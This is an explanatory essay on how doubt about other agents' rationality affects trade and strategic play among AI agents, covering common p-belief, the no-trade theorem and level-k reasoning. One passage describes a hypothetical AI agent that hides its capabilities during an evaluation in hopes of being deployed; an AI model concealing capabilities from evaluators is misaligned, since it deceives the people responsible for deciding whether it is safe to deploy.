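# How doubt about other agents' rationality destabilizes interactions among AI agents

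## What it means to doubt another agent's rationality

Game theory studies decisions in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. Its textbook models usually assume that all players are rational and know this about one another. AI agents, programs that use an AI model to make decisions on someone's behalf, now trade, negotiate and compete with one another, but they seldom have grounds to be certain that the others are rational. Epistemic game theory, a branch that took shape in the 1980s, studies what follows when players hold different beliefs about each other's reasoning.

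Suppose an AI agent buys contracts for a firm. An agent it has never dealt with offers to sell it a contract for $90 that pays out at the end of the month. The buyer estimates that the contract will pay $100. The seller may have information suggesting a payout of $80. It may have misread the terms and set the price too low. Or it may have no special information and be betting that the buyer is the one who has made a mistake.

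Without the bet, the buyer's decision depends only on how likely it thinks the seller is to have blundered. If the buyer assigns probability q to the seller being informed and 1 − q to a blunder, the expected value of accepting is 80q + 100(1 − q) − 90, which is positive only when q is below one half. With the bet, the buyer also has to consider what the seller believes about the buyer's competence.

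### Rationality, belief and equilibrium

In this literature, a belief is an assignment of probabilities. An agent is rational when it chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given its information and beliefs. This does not require accurate beliefs or sensible payoffs. A seller that trusts a false report and prices a contract accordingly is still rational, even though it is mistaken. An agent doubts another's rationality when it assigns positive probability to the possibility that the other does not choose rationally.

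Given a belief about what the other agents will do, an action is a best response if no other action has a higher expected payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each agent, in which each strategy is a best response to the others.

A higher-order belief is a belief about what another agent believes, including its beliefs about further beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes rationality as a match between what an agent does and what it believes. Judging whether another agent is rational therefore requires a belief about its beliefs, not just a forecast of its action. For example, selling an asset at $90 is rational for an agent that expects it to pay out $80, but not for one that expects $100.

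The number of levels of belief an argument requires depends on the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) works through a four-move "centipede" game, in which Alan and Fiona take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass the move to the other. If each could trust the other to keep passing, each would expect a payoff of 3. Alan instead reasons backwards from Fiona's last move, concludes that she would stop before he could gain, and ends the game at once with 1 for each. To reason this way, he must know that Fiona knows he is rational, and that she knows that he knows she is rational.

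Doubt about another agent's rationality does not always upset an equilibrium, because common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for equilibrium play. In one game, Ann and Bob each pick one of two options. They get 2 each if both pick the first, 1 each if both pick the second, and nothing if they differ. Ann is certain that Bob will pick the second option, so she picks it too. But she gives probability one half to Bob's choice being irrational, since he may think her two choices equally likely, in which case the first option would give him an expected 1 and the second only 0.5. Bob has the same doubt about Ann. Their choices still form a Nash equilibrium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. If instead Ann is certain that Bob will pick the second option while Bob is certain that Ann will pick the first, both respond rationally to their beliefs and both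 get nothing.

Ann's best choice depends only on her forecast of Bob's action. Her beliefs about his reasoning matter because she usually bases that forecast on them. Doubt about his rationality therefore affects her best choice only if it changes her forecast.

When the forecast does change, the direction of the agent's response depends on the game. Actions are strategic complements when an agent wants to do more of something the more it expects others to do. For example, each depositor in a shaky bank has more reason to withdraw money if the others are about to. Actions are strategic substitutes when expecting others to do more makes an agent want to do less. Output decisions by firms that sell the same good are often strategic substitutes, because a rival's extra output lowers the price and makes producing more less profitable.

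### Common knowledge and common p-belief

If every student arrives in class knowing that the instructor will be late, the lateness is mutual knowledge, though each may think that nobody else knows. If one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Neeman (1996), in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*, applies the distinction to markets. Two traders who shake hands on a deal make it common knowledge. If they instead send separate orders to a market maker, who will match them if he can, they don't even know when they send them that a trade will take place.

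Certainty at every level is a lot to ask. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, kept the endless chain but weakened its links, from "knows" to "believes with probability at least p". Write Bᵢᵖ(E) for the set of states of the world in which agent i, given its information, gives the event E a probability of at least p. For an event C, set

C₀ = C, and for every n ≥ 1, Cₙ = the states that lie in Bᵢᵖ(Cₙ₋₁) for every agent i.

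The event C is common p-belief at a state if that state lies in all of C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. Monderer and Samet proved that this can be established without checking infinitely many levels. It is enough to find an event E that is true at that state and such that, whenever E occurs, everyone believes E and C each with probability at least p. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) extended the result to agents with uncountably many possible signals.

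In the following game, also from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both players can be rational, and be sure that the other is, without their rationality being common knowledge. Each cell lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Bob plays l | Bob plays c | Bob plays r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays x | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann plays y | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Ann plays z | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Bob can never rationally play r, because l gives him a higher payoff whatever Ann does. Ann is certain that Bob is rational and thinks he is equally likely to play l or c. She plays x, which gives her an expected payoff of 2, and no other action would give her more. Bob plays l. He assigns probability one half to Ann having these beliefs and playing x, and one half to her thinking he is equally likely to play r or c and therefore playing z. Playing z would also be rational given those beliefs, since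 its expected payoff is 2 and no other action has a higher one. Bob is therefore certain that Ann is rational, but he thinks there is an even chance that she doubts his rationality.

If C is the event that Ann and Bob are both rational, the actual state is in C₁ for every p, but in C₂ only if p is at most ½. So ½ is the highest p for which rationality is common p-belief here. Bob's suspicion is also false, since Ann in fact trusts his reasoning completely.

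Agents can doubt each other's rationality even when all of them are rational. Neeman gives the example of a trader who normally reads the news on the way to the office and trades sensibly at nine. If he is late, a junior may buy where he would have sold. Even if no one is ever late, it is enough that some traders suspect that others suspect that somebody might be. Neeman proves that doubts like this can revive speculation between otherwise rational traders. An agent can therefore doubt others' reasoning without reasoning badly itself, and vice versa.

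Whether a chain of beliefs about beliefs holds also depends on whether each step refers to both agents or to one at a time. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives an example with six equally likely states and an event that holds in states 1, 2 and 3. The first agent can tell apart the groups {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}, while the second can tell apart only {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6}. Suppose an agent believes something when it assigns it a probability of at least 0.6. Both agents then believe the event in states 1 and 3, and both believe that both believe it only in state 3. The next level holds in no state, so the event is not common 0.6-belief anywhere. Yet in state 3 the chain "the first believes that the second believes that the first believes…" holds at every length, as does the chain that starts with the second agent. The results differ because an agent can be fairly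 confident of each step separately without being fairly confident that all of them hold together.

### Doubts that look alike

The economist John Harsanyi, whose papers of 1967–68 founded the theory of games with incomplete information, listed what a player may not know about the others: their payoffs, the facilities and strategies available to them, and how much information they have. He did not list whether they choose well. In practice, all these doubts, including doubt about rationality, are easy to confuse because they can lead a cautious agent to do the same thing.

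In a variation on the buyer example, the buyer likes the price but has to rely on the seller to pay out $100 at the end of the month. The seller faces a $150 penalty if it doesn't pay. The buyer declines in each of the following cases.

The buyer may doubt the seller's rationality. In this case, the seller knows both figures, has the money and cares only about money, so paying is clearly cheaper, but the buyer fears it will default anyway. To test this doubt, the buyer can look at the seller's past choices in situations where its payoffs and information were clear, ideally where one option was worse whatever happened, like Bob's r.

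The buyer may doubt the seller's intentions. If the seller's owner is a rival who would gain $200 from the buyer's embarrassment, it is rational for the seller to default. The buyer should find out who owns the seller and what else the owner has at stake. A penalty above $300 would also remove the problem, though no penalty would help if the seller did not respond to penalties.

The doubt may concern information. A notice moved the payment date forward, and the seller may never have received it. Message logs would show whether it did, and if it didn't, a reminder would fix the problem. Or the doubt may concern capability. The seller knows the date and intends to pay, but may lack access to the account. A one-dollar test transfer would reveal more about that than any study of its past bargaining.

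Capability and rationality are sometimes hard to separate. An agent that picks the more expensive of two options is not rational under the definition above, even if it did so because it could not work out in the time allowed which was cheaper. One could instead count the time and effort of thinking as part of the problem, in which case a quick, rough choice may be the best available.

An observer can mistake an AI system's false beliefs for irrationality. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025), which develops a way of diagramming games whose players disagree about what game they are in, describes a hypothetical AI agent under evaluation. The human evaluator can see how capable the agent is and wants to know whether it reports this honestly. The human's payoff is 1 for deploying an honest agent and −5 for deploying a dishonest one, while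 the agent's payoff is 1 if it is deployed and −1 if it is not. But the agent believes that the test is for dangerous capabilities, that the human cannot observe them directly, and that only a weak system will pass. If it is highly capable, it therefore hides this, and the human sees the lie and does not deploy it. The agent chose well for the game it thought it was playing, but to an onlooker it seems to have defeated itself for no reason. The remedy is to correct its beliefs about the test.

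### Faulty agents as agents with unusual payoffs

Harsanyi argued that all uncertainty about the structure of a game can be reduced to uncertainty about payoffs. A faulty agent can often be modeled the same way, as a rational agent with unusual payoffs. For example, a program that offers every contract at $90, whatever the contract is worth, behaves exactly like one that earns a large private reward for quoting $90. A trading partner who only wants to predict the next quote can assume the program has that reward and predict just as accurately.

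In *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, Aumann and Sorin (1989) study two players who repeat a game in which one outcome is best for both. Each player gives a small probability to the other following a fixed rule with limited memory instead of maximising its payoff. The rule-follower could equally be described as maximising a different payoff, one that rewards following the rule. Under either description, all the pure-strategy equilibria (those without randomising) give the players close to the best outcome, so a little doubt helps them in this case.

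The translation has drawbacks, though. In the usual models with uncertain payoffs, everyone chooses optimally given what they know, so nobody in the model can suspect anybody of irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a convention among people who use the models, and the mathematics doesn't require it. But modelers who follow the convention have to represent Bob's worry that Ann doubts his reasoning as a worry about something else.

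Explaining an error by unusual payoffs also leads to wrong predictions about other situations. An agent that wanted to quote $90 would resist correction and accept some loss to keep quoting it. An agent that quotes $90 because of a misplaced decimal point would do neither, and may stop when its operator rewrites the instructions. The unusual-payoffs explanation also implies that the seller got what it wanted, when the error has lost its owner money.

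### Why the question arises for AI agents

People can assume a good deal about how a stranger thinks. It is harder to make such assumptions about an LLM agent, a large language model that makes decisions in a game, market or task. Different developers build the models, and a single developer may have several versions in service at once. Two agents running the same version may have different prompts or different reasoning budgets, which limit how much computation they can use before acting. Any of these differences can change how an agent responds to the same offer, and the other side often sees only the offer and a few messages, with no sign of which model wrote them.

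*Sequential Causal Normal Form Games* (Thumm, 2026) concludes that theories of AI agents should include uncertainty about opponents' capabilities rather than assume that everyone best-responds. The evidence is indirect. Thumm extended a standard leader-follower model to allow for instinctive as well as deliberate choice, and found no gain in welfare in any of 100 simulated games, none of which involved language models. The conclusion still seems reasonable, because agents can differ in many hidden settings.

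An agent that meets a copy of itself, with the same prompt and budget, can guess what the copy will do by asking what it would do in the copy's place. That shortcut is unreliable in a mixed population, where agents run on different models. The buyer would see the same $90 offer whether it came from a system that had priced the contract better than the buyer could or from one that had misread the terms.

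## Why rational traders should refuse to bet, and how slight doubt changes this

When a seller offers a contract for $90, the offer is evidence about what the contract is worth. Two theorems, from 1976 and 1982, extend this reasoning to show that if traders start from the same beliefs and their rationality is common knowledge, private information gives them no reason to bet against each other. Yet many people in actual markets seem to make such bets. One explanation is that they suspect each other of making mistakes, and even a very slight suspicion can be enough.

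### Aumann's agreement theorem

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it receives any private information. Its posterior is the probability it gives to an event afterwards. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two agents have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if they are based on quite different information.

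Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they share these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Agreement takes longer if neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin. Someone who saw three heads and one tail would also report 2/3, so the other person can't infer the evidence from that figure alone. But the theorem implies that if they keep exchanging revised figures, they will eventually agree.

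The proof treats each person's information as sorting the possible states of the world into groups. A person knows which group contains the true state, but cannot tell apart the states within it. Let P be the smallest set that contains the true state and consists of whole groups for both people. Anything that is common knowledge holds throughout P. Suppose it is common knowledge that the two people's posteriors for the event are q₁ and q₂. The event then has probability q₁ in each of the first person's groups inside P, and therefore has probability q₁ given P as a whole. By the same argument, it has probability q₂ given P. The event has only one probability given P, so q₁ = q₂.

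Two people can know each other's posterior probabilities for an event and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states and an event that occurs in states 1 and 4. The first person can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the second only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. In state 1, the first person's posterior is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. They can still disagree because the second person thinks the state might be 3, in which case the first would not know whether the second's posterior was 1/3 or 1.

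Aumann knew that people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree about probabilities. He suggested that one possible reason is that each suspects the other of miscalculating. He meant systematic biases, like those the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented, rather than arithmetic mistakes.

### The no-trade theorem

In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) apply similar reasoning to markets. They ask whether a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop should use it to speculate. Their answer depends on several premises.

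The traders start from an efficient allocation, meaning that before the private information arrives, no trade would make some of them better off without making others worse off. Anyone who wanted insurance has already bought it, so the only reason left to trade is the hope of winning a bet. The traders are also at least weakly risk-averse, so they do not gamble for its own sake.

The traders share a prior, though Milgrom and Stokey's result requires slightly less. They may disagree about how likely a drought is, as long as they agree on how likely any given crop report would be if a drought were coming.

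Finally, when the traders trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone finds it at least as good as not trading. Milgrom and Stokey derive this from common knowledge that every trader is rational and uses all the available information.

Under these premises, every trader is indifferent between trading and not trading. If all of them are strictly risk-averse, they do not trade at all. If it were common knowledge that everyone accepted a trade and that at least one trader strictly gained from it, the traders could have signed a contract in advance to make that trade whenever those circumstances arose. Nobody would have expected to lose by signing and someone would have expected to gain, which contradicts the premise that the starting allocation was efficient. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's refusal to join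 any club that would have him.

Milgrom and Stokey also give an example in which agent 2 will pay agent 1 a dollar if a certain event occurs, and agent 1 will pay agent 2 a dollar if it doesn't. There are five possible signals, and neither agent can always tell which one has arrived.

| Signal | Probability that it arrives and the event occurs | Probability that it arrives and the event does not occur | Agent 1 sees | Agent 2 sees |
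|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose signal 3 arrives. Agent 1 sees "3 or 4" and puts the event's probability at 2/3. Agent 2 sees "2 or 3" and puts it at 1/3. If they reason no further, both accept the bet. A little more thought does not change this. Agent 2's own information would favor the bet at both signal 3 and signal 4, so agent 1 learns nothing from agent 2's acceptance.

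Further reasoning does change this. At signal 5, agent 1 would know the signal and refuse, because the event would have a probability of only 0.2. So if agent 2 sees "4 or 5" and agent 1 accepts, the signal must be 4, where agent 2 has a one-in-four chance of winning. Agent 2 therefore refuses when it sees "4 or 5". Agent 1, seeing "3 or 4", can conclude that agent 2 will accept only at signal 3, where the chances are even. The expected gain is then zero, so even a slightly risk-averse agent declines.

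A small extension of the example can make both agents accept the bet. Suppose agent 1 assigns probability r to agent 2 being naive, meaning that agent 2 accepts whenever its own information favors the bet. A naive agent 2 would also accept at signal 4, where agent 1 has a 3/4 chance of winning and an expected gain of 50 cents. Given agent 1's information, signal 4 has a probability of 2/3, so accepting has an expected gain of r/3 dollars, which is positive for any r above zero. Agent 2, seeing "2 or 3", can reason about agent 1 in the same way. At signal 3, both therefore accept and expect to profit, although neither is naive and the bet is even.

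Agent 1 can expect to profit even if it is certain that agent 2 is rational. A rational agent 2 that sees "4 or 5" will accept the bet if it assigns a probability above two-thirds to agent 1 accepting any bet offered, because its expected winnings at signal 5 then outweigh its expected losses at signal 4. If agent 1 assigns probability r to agent 2 holding this belief, agent 1's expected gain is again r/3.

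In Milgrom and Stokey's theory, prices can adjust to reflect everything traders collectively know without anyone trading on their private information. A trader's own signal then adds nothing to what the price change has revealed. Prices in laboratory markets reflect much less of what traders know. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a study of AI traders in a prediction market, cites Page and Siemroth's analysis of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of traders' private information.

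The volume of trading in securities markets is also a problem for the theorem. Neeman quotes the economist Stephen Ross, who found it hard to imagine that the modest trading people need to rebalance their portfolios has much to do with that volume.

### Ways around the theorem

Each attempt to explain why trade happens anyway drops or weakens a premise. Many finance models include traders who need cash or want to hedge a risk, which drops the premise that the starting allocation is efficient. Others include traders who misunderstand the market, which drops the premise that everyone is rational. Economists call both kinds noise traders, and informed traders can profit at their expense. *A Model of Rational Speculative Trade* has no noise traders. All its traders are rational and trade only on private information, but trading also lets them experiment, and what they learn can make up for the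 risk that the other side knows more.

Dropping the assumption of a common prior can also make trade possible. Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, worked out which differences in prior beliefs lead to trade. The answer is simplest for risk-neutral traders, who care only about expected money. *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Morris, 2020) explains that such traders have a mutually acceptable bet if and only if no common prior could have produced their beliefs.

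Morris (2009), in *Trade and Information*, gives an example with two equally likely outcomes. Alice receives a signal about which will occur. She thinks the signal is right three times in four, while Bob thinks it is right two times in three. Alice names an outcome. Bob pays her $24 if she is right, and she pays him $60 if she is wrong. Alice expects to gain $3 on average, and Bob expects to gain $4. A go-between could charge each of them $2 for arranging the bet and make $4 without risk.

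Alice and Bob disagree about the accuracy of a signal and bet on exactly that, though each can regard the other as perfectly rational. *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* reports that in zero-sum settings where traders can write detailed contracts, they similarly trade on their disagreements and not on their private information. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), a review from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, explains that differing beliefs can also lead rational traders to pay more for an asset than they think it is worth, in the hope of reselling it.

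Different priors alone may not be enough to produce trade. Dow, Madrigal and Werlang (1990), in *Preferences, common knowledge and speculative trade*, showed that, whatever traders' priors, new information creates no further trade if they can write contracts on every contingency beforehand. Alice and Bob, for instance, could have bet on the signal's accuracy before it arrived. According to Neeman, this result differs from Morris's because the two use different definitions of an efficient starting point. Gizatulina and Hellman (2019), in *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors*, call it a misperception that different priors undo the no-trade theorem. In their account, speculation remains impossible while rationality is common knowledge, but both sides can accept it once at least one of them assigns a slight probability to the other being irrational.

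Whether agents share a prior is a hard question. Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, but traders may never have been in that position. Morris points out that without a real earlier stage at which they agreed, assuming a common prior comes close to assuming that they won't trade, because beliefs fit a common prior exactly when there cannot be common knowledge of willingness to trade. Copies of one language model are unusual in having had such a stage, which agents from different developers lack. The copies are identical until their prompts differ, so one can treat the prompts as private information, provided the model updates on them as probability theory requires.

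A trader may also fail to conceive of some possibilities. Meier and Schipper describe a case in which traders have a common prior and are certain of each other's willingness to trade, yet strictly prefer to trade because they are aware of different things. The usual versions of the theorem rule this out by assuming that everyone can conceive of every state of the world.

Common knowledge at the moment of trade may matter less than it seems. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) points out that the theorem also holds for traders who agree at different times, as long as it is common knowledge between them, when each one agrees, that the deal is rational. Neeman went further and dropped the assumption that the trade is common knowledge.

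### Neeman's result

In Neeman's model, each of two traders can buy, sell or refrain, and a trade goes through only if one buys and the other sells. A trader's rationality, judged against the other trader's actual strategy, is an event, meaning that a trader can be rational in some states of the world and not in others. Each trader can therefore assign a probability to the other's rationality, as they can to a rise in the price of grain.

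Neeman first proved a stronger version of the no-trade theorem. If the starting allocation is efficient, both traders are rational with probability 1, and they trade with positive probability, then neither can strictly prefer trading to not trading. The proof adds up each trader's expected payoff over everything it might learn. If either trader gained overall, the starting allocation could not have been efficient.

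Suppose a contract usually pays nothing. There is a 5% chance of good news, which makes it pay $1,000, and a 5% chance of bad news, which makes its holder owe $1,000. Only the seller hears good news, and only the buyer hears bad news. The proposed price is zero.

A buyer that has heard nothing can rule out bad news. It puts the probability of good news at 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, and the contract's expected value at $52.63. A seller that has heard nothing puts the value at −$52.63. The buyer values the contract more than the seller does, which seems to favor a trade. But a seller that has heard good news will refuse to sell, so the buyer can get the contract only when there is no news and it is worth nothing. Likewise, a buyer that has heard bad news will refuse to buy, so the seller can sell the contract only when it is worth nothing. Both are therefore indifferent to trading, as the theorem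 requires.

Now suppose the traders occasionally make mistakes. In 2% of the cases where the seller has heard good news, it sells anyway, perhaps because someone left an old order running. This happens only 0.1% of the time overall, but the buyer gains $1,000 when it does. For a buyer that has heard nothing, buying therefore has an expected value of about $1.05 (0.001 × 1,000 ÷ 0.95). If the buyer is equally prone to buying after bad news, selling has the same value for a seller that has heard nothing. So when there is no news, both strictly prefer to trade, although neither has made a mistake and the contract pays nothing.

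The traders' doubt can also be small. When there is no news, each trader assigns a probability of 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%, to there being no news. The trade and the rationality of both traders are therefore common p-belief for every p up to 94.7%. If good and bad news each had a probability of 0.5%, this limit would rise to 99.5%. The expected gain would shrink, but larger payments would restore it, and risk-neutral traders will accept such a bet at any size.

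Neeman proved that this works in general. Take any probability of irrational action above zero, however small, and any p below 1, however large. The traders can then have a bet that both strictly prefer to make, with trade and rationality common p-belief, if and only if their information is p-overlapping. This condition has two parts:

- Each trader has a set of situations in which it is willing to trade, and whenever it is in one of them, it gives probability at least p to the other trader being in one of its own.
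- The two sets never coincide exactly, and neither do any parts of them that the traders can tell apart from the rest.

In the example, each trader's set is the case in which it has heard nothing. The first part of the condition lets the traders be almost sure of each other. The second part keeps the trade from becoming common knowledge, which would make the trade impossible again. This second part holds here because the buyer hears nothing when the news is good and the seller hears nothing when it is bad.

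Agents can make large bets even when they nearly agree about probabilities. Neeman showed elsewhere that when two agents with a common prior have posteriors that are common p-belief, the posteriors can differ by at most 1 − p. The buyer and seller differ by exactly that amount, since one puts the probability of good news at 5.3% and the other at zero. A large enough payment turns this into a large difference in value. Risk aversion limits the trading volume, because traders want compensation for the added risk, but the result still holds for traders who tolerate risk well enough.

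None of the slips needs to happen, as with the trader who might be late to the office. But with a common prior, each trader must assign its own slips the same probability as the other trader does, and it expects to lose as much on average from its own mistakes as it gains from the other's. Neeman notes that different priors would remove this awkwardness, since each trader could then think itself perfectly rational and only the other fallible.

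The result also assumes equilibrium, meaning that each trader correctly forecasts the other's strategy. Without correct forecasts, two traders can bet even when their rationality is common knowledge, just as Ann and Bob can each respond rationally to a wrong forecast and both get nothing. Neeman finds this explanation of betting less satisfactory for markets, because traders are likely to learn something about each other's choices over time.

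Sonsino (1995), in *"Impossibility of speculation" theorems with noisy information*, found that some noise in the traders' information can be enough to break the no-trade result, though the result holds again as the noise approaches zero. This seems to contradict Neeman's proof that traders who are rational in every state cannot gain from trading, since all of Sonsino's traders are rational in every state.

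The two results conflict only because the models define trade differently. Sonsino assumes that two traders will trade whenever they expect different values from a bet. Under this assumption, the buyer, who values the contract at $52.63, and the seller, who values it at −$52.63, would trade even without any slips. Each calculates the contract's value as if the other would accept in every state. Neeman's traders consider that the other might refuse, which reduces the contract's value to zero. Neeman therefore regards Sonsino's traders as irrational, although Sonsino's model does not make this explicit.

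In both models, with the traders' information held fixed, trade stops being common p-belief once p is close enough to 1. In the example, this happens when p is above 94.7%. Neeman can make trade common p-belief for p arbitrarily close to 1 only by choosing different information for each p.

### How much doubt a bet needs

When betting is free, as in these examples, any doubt can be enough to make traders bet, but a cost of betting sets a minimum level of doubt. Suppose an event has an even chance of occurring, and two traders each have a signal about it that is right 70% of the time, with the signals independent given the outcome. The loser of a bet pays the winner $1, and each side also pays 5 cents to take part. A careful trader bets only on the outcome its signal favors, while a reckless trader accepts any bet. Both traders are in fact careful, but each assigns probability q to the other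 being reckless.

A reckless trader's acceptance carries no information. Against such a trader, a careful one wins 70% of the time and expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = $0.40 before the cost. A careful trader accepts only if its signal points the other way. Two opposed signals of equal accuracy cancel out, so the chances are then even and the expected gain before the cost is zero. Given one's own signal, the other's is opposed with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The expected net gain from offering a bet is therefore

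q(0.40 − 0.05) + (1 − q) × 0.42 × (0 − 0.05) = 0.371q − 0.021,

which is positive once q exceeds about 5.7%.

If q is 10%, each trader expects to gain 1.6 cents by offering to bet. Whenever their signals are opposed, they bet and together lose 10 cents. Reducing the cost from five cents each to one lowers the threshold to about 1.1%, so agents that can trade very cheaply need very little doubt to start betting.

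Some betting continues even below the threshold. The calculation assumes that careful traders always bet when their signal favors it. If they all abstained, only reckless traders would accept, and offering a bet would be profitable at any q above zero. Betting is therefore a strategic substitute among careful traders, meaning that each gains less from betting when the others bet more. In equilibrium, they bet some of the time. At a q of 1% and a cost of five cents, they bet about 17% of the time, which brings their expected gain down to exactly zero.

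Experience should reduce these doubts. Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Learning and Belief Based Trade*, show that no-trade results can come from learning, even without common knowledge of the gains from trade or a Nash equilibrium. Two careful traders who kept betting with each other would find that they won half their bets instead of 70%, and each should then lower its estimate of q. This works only if the record stays relevant. A record of bets against one version of a model may be a poor guide to the next version, and an agent that cannot tell which model it faces may not know which record to use.

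### Trade from limited computation

Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, propose a source of trade that doesn't involve doubt about anyone's rationality. Their agents have the same beliefs and information, but limited computing power. The main example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails on a coin. The first player gets 1 if the coins match, the second gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability.

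In Li and Deng's version, each player commits at the start to an infinite sequence of heads and tails and receives its average payoff over all rounds. After some initial stretch, the sequence must repeat a block of fixed length. The block's length represents the player's computing power, all of which players must use at first.

Suppose the first player repeats HT and the second repeats HTT. Over six rounds, every move in one block meets every move in the other exactly once, so each player effectively faces a random mix. The first player averages 1/2. Always playing tails would raise this to 2/3, so it can gain at most 1/6 by switching. With longer blocks of slightly different lengths, suitable sequences reduce this possible gain towards zero, and the players approach an equilibrium.

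If the blocks have the same length, they line up in every round. At least one player then averages no more than 1/2, and that player could win every round by switching to a block with the right reply to each of the other's moves. The possible gain is therefore at least 1/2, however long the blocks are. Li and Deng prove more generally that agents whose growing power is nearly equal can approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if, from some point on, their block lengths always differ. If players may also choose shorter blocks than their power allows, matching pennies has no equilibrium for any pair of lengths, because one player can always gain at least 1/3 by switching.

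Li and Deng call an equilibrium "no trade" and the failure to reach one "trade". They conclude that identical AI agents may trade more than slightly different ones, and warn that trading could stop if slightly different agents always used all their computing power. The mathematics doesn't support this, because matching pennies has no asset, no price and no private information, and neither player can decline to take part. The no-trade theorem rules out only bets that rest on private information, so an equilibrium can still involve plenty of trade, as when a farmer buys insurance.

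The instability also comes partly from the setup. The players choose their sequences once and never react to each other, so the "persistent strategic adjustments" that Li and Deng describe do not occur in the model but are an interpretation of the possible gain from switching. To get that gain, a player would have to know the other's whole sequence. Two players who tossed a fair coin every round would have no profitable switch, however similar they were. The model does support the narrower point that, in competitive games, an opponent that can predict a fixed routine can exploit it, and an identical copy may be well placed to predict it.

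## How many steps agents reason, and how many they expect of others

In Milgrom and Stokey's example, traders who reason only a step or two accept a bet they would decline after a few more steps. Whether traders make such bets therefore depends on how many steps they reason and how many they expect of the other side. Economists study both with the guessing game, also called a beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins.

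### From 100 down to 0

The target is two-thirds of the average guess, which cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7. A higher guess never does better than 66.7 and sometimes does worse, so a rational player rules it out. If the player expects everyone else to rule out such guesses too, the target cannot exceed 44.4. Expecting the others to share this expectation lowers the limit to 29.6, and repeating the argument leads to 0, the game's Nash equilibrium. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports that this takes 11 steps when guesses are whole numbers. The first step requires only that the player is rational, and each later step adds a level of belief about the others' rationality.

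Level-k models describe players who stop reasoning after k steps. A level-0 player guesses at random without considering the others, so its guesses average 50. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players and guesses 33.3, and a level-2 player best-responds to level-1 players and guesses 22.2. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. This formula assumes the group is so large that one player's guess barely changes the average. In a group of three, a player's own guess makes up a third of the average, so a player facing two opponents who average 50 must guess 28.6 to hit the target.

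Every player at level 1 or above is rational, because it best-responds to its beliefs. A level-1 player is certain that nobody else is reasoning. A level-2 player is certain that the others are rational and that they doubt everyone else's rationality. This resembles the earlier game in which Bob trusted Ann's reasoning but suspected that she doubted his. The model's weakness is that every player believes all the others reason exactly one step less than it does.

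The cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed in 2004, relaxes this assumption. A player who takes k steps expects other players to take anywhere from 0 to k − 1 steps, in the same relative proportions as in the actual population. The usual version sets these proportions with a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average number of steps. The last column of this table assumes an average of 1.5.

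| Steps | Highest guess left after elimination | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 29.6 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In the cognitive hierarchy, guesses barely fall after the third step. The population's average guess is 33.5, so the target is 22.3, and the guesses of players who reason more steps approach that number instead of 0.

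*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) combines the two models in one formula, in which a player gives less weight to levels further below its own. If each step down halves the weight, a two-step player guesses 25, between the two models' predictions.

### Shallow reasoning or low expectations

Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment is the standard reference for how people play. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) recounts that the experiment's first-round guesses clustered near 37. This suggests that people reasoned one or two steps down from 50. With an average of 37, the target is 24.7, so a level-2 guess would have missed by 2.5 and a guess of 0 by almost 25.

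A player who guesses 22 may have stopped after two steps of reasoning. But the same guess can come from a player who worked out that 0 is the equilibrium, correctly judged that most of the others would not get there, and therefore guessed higher.

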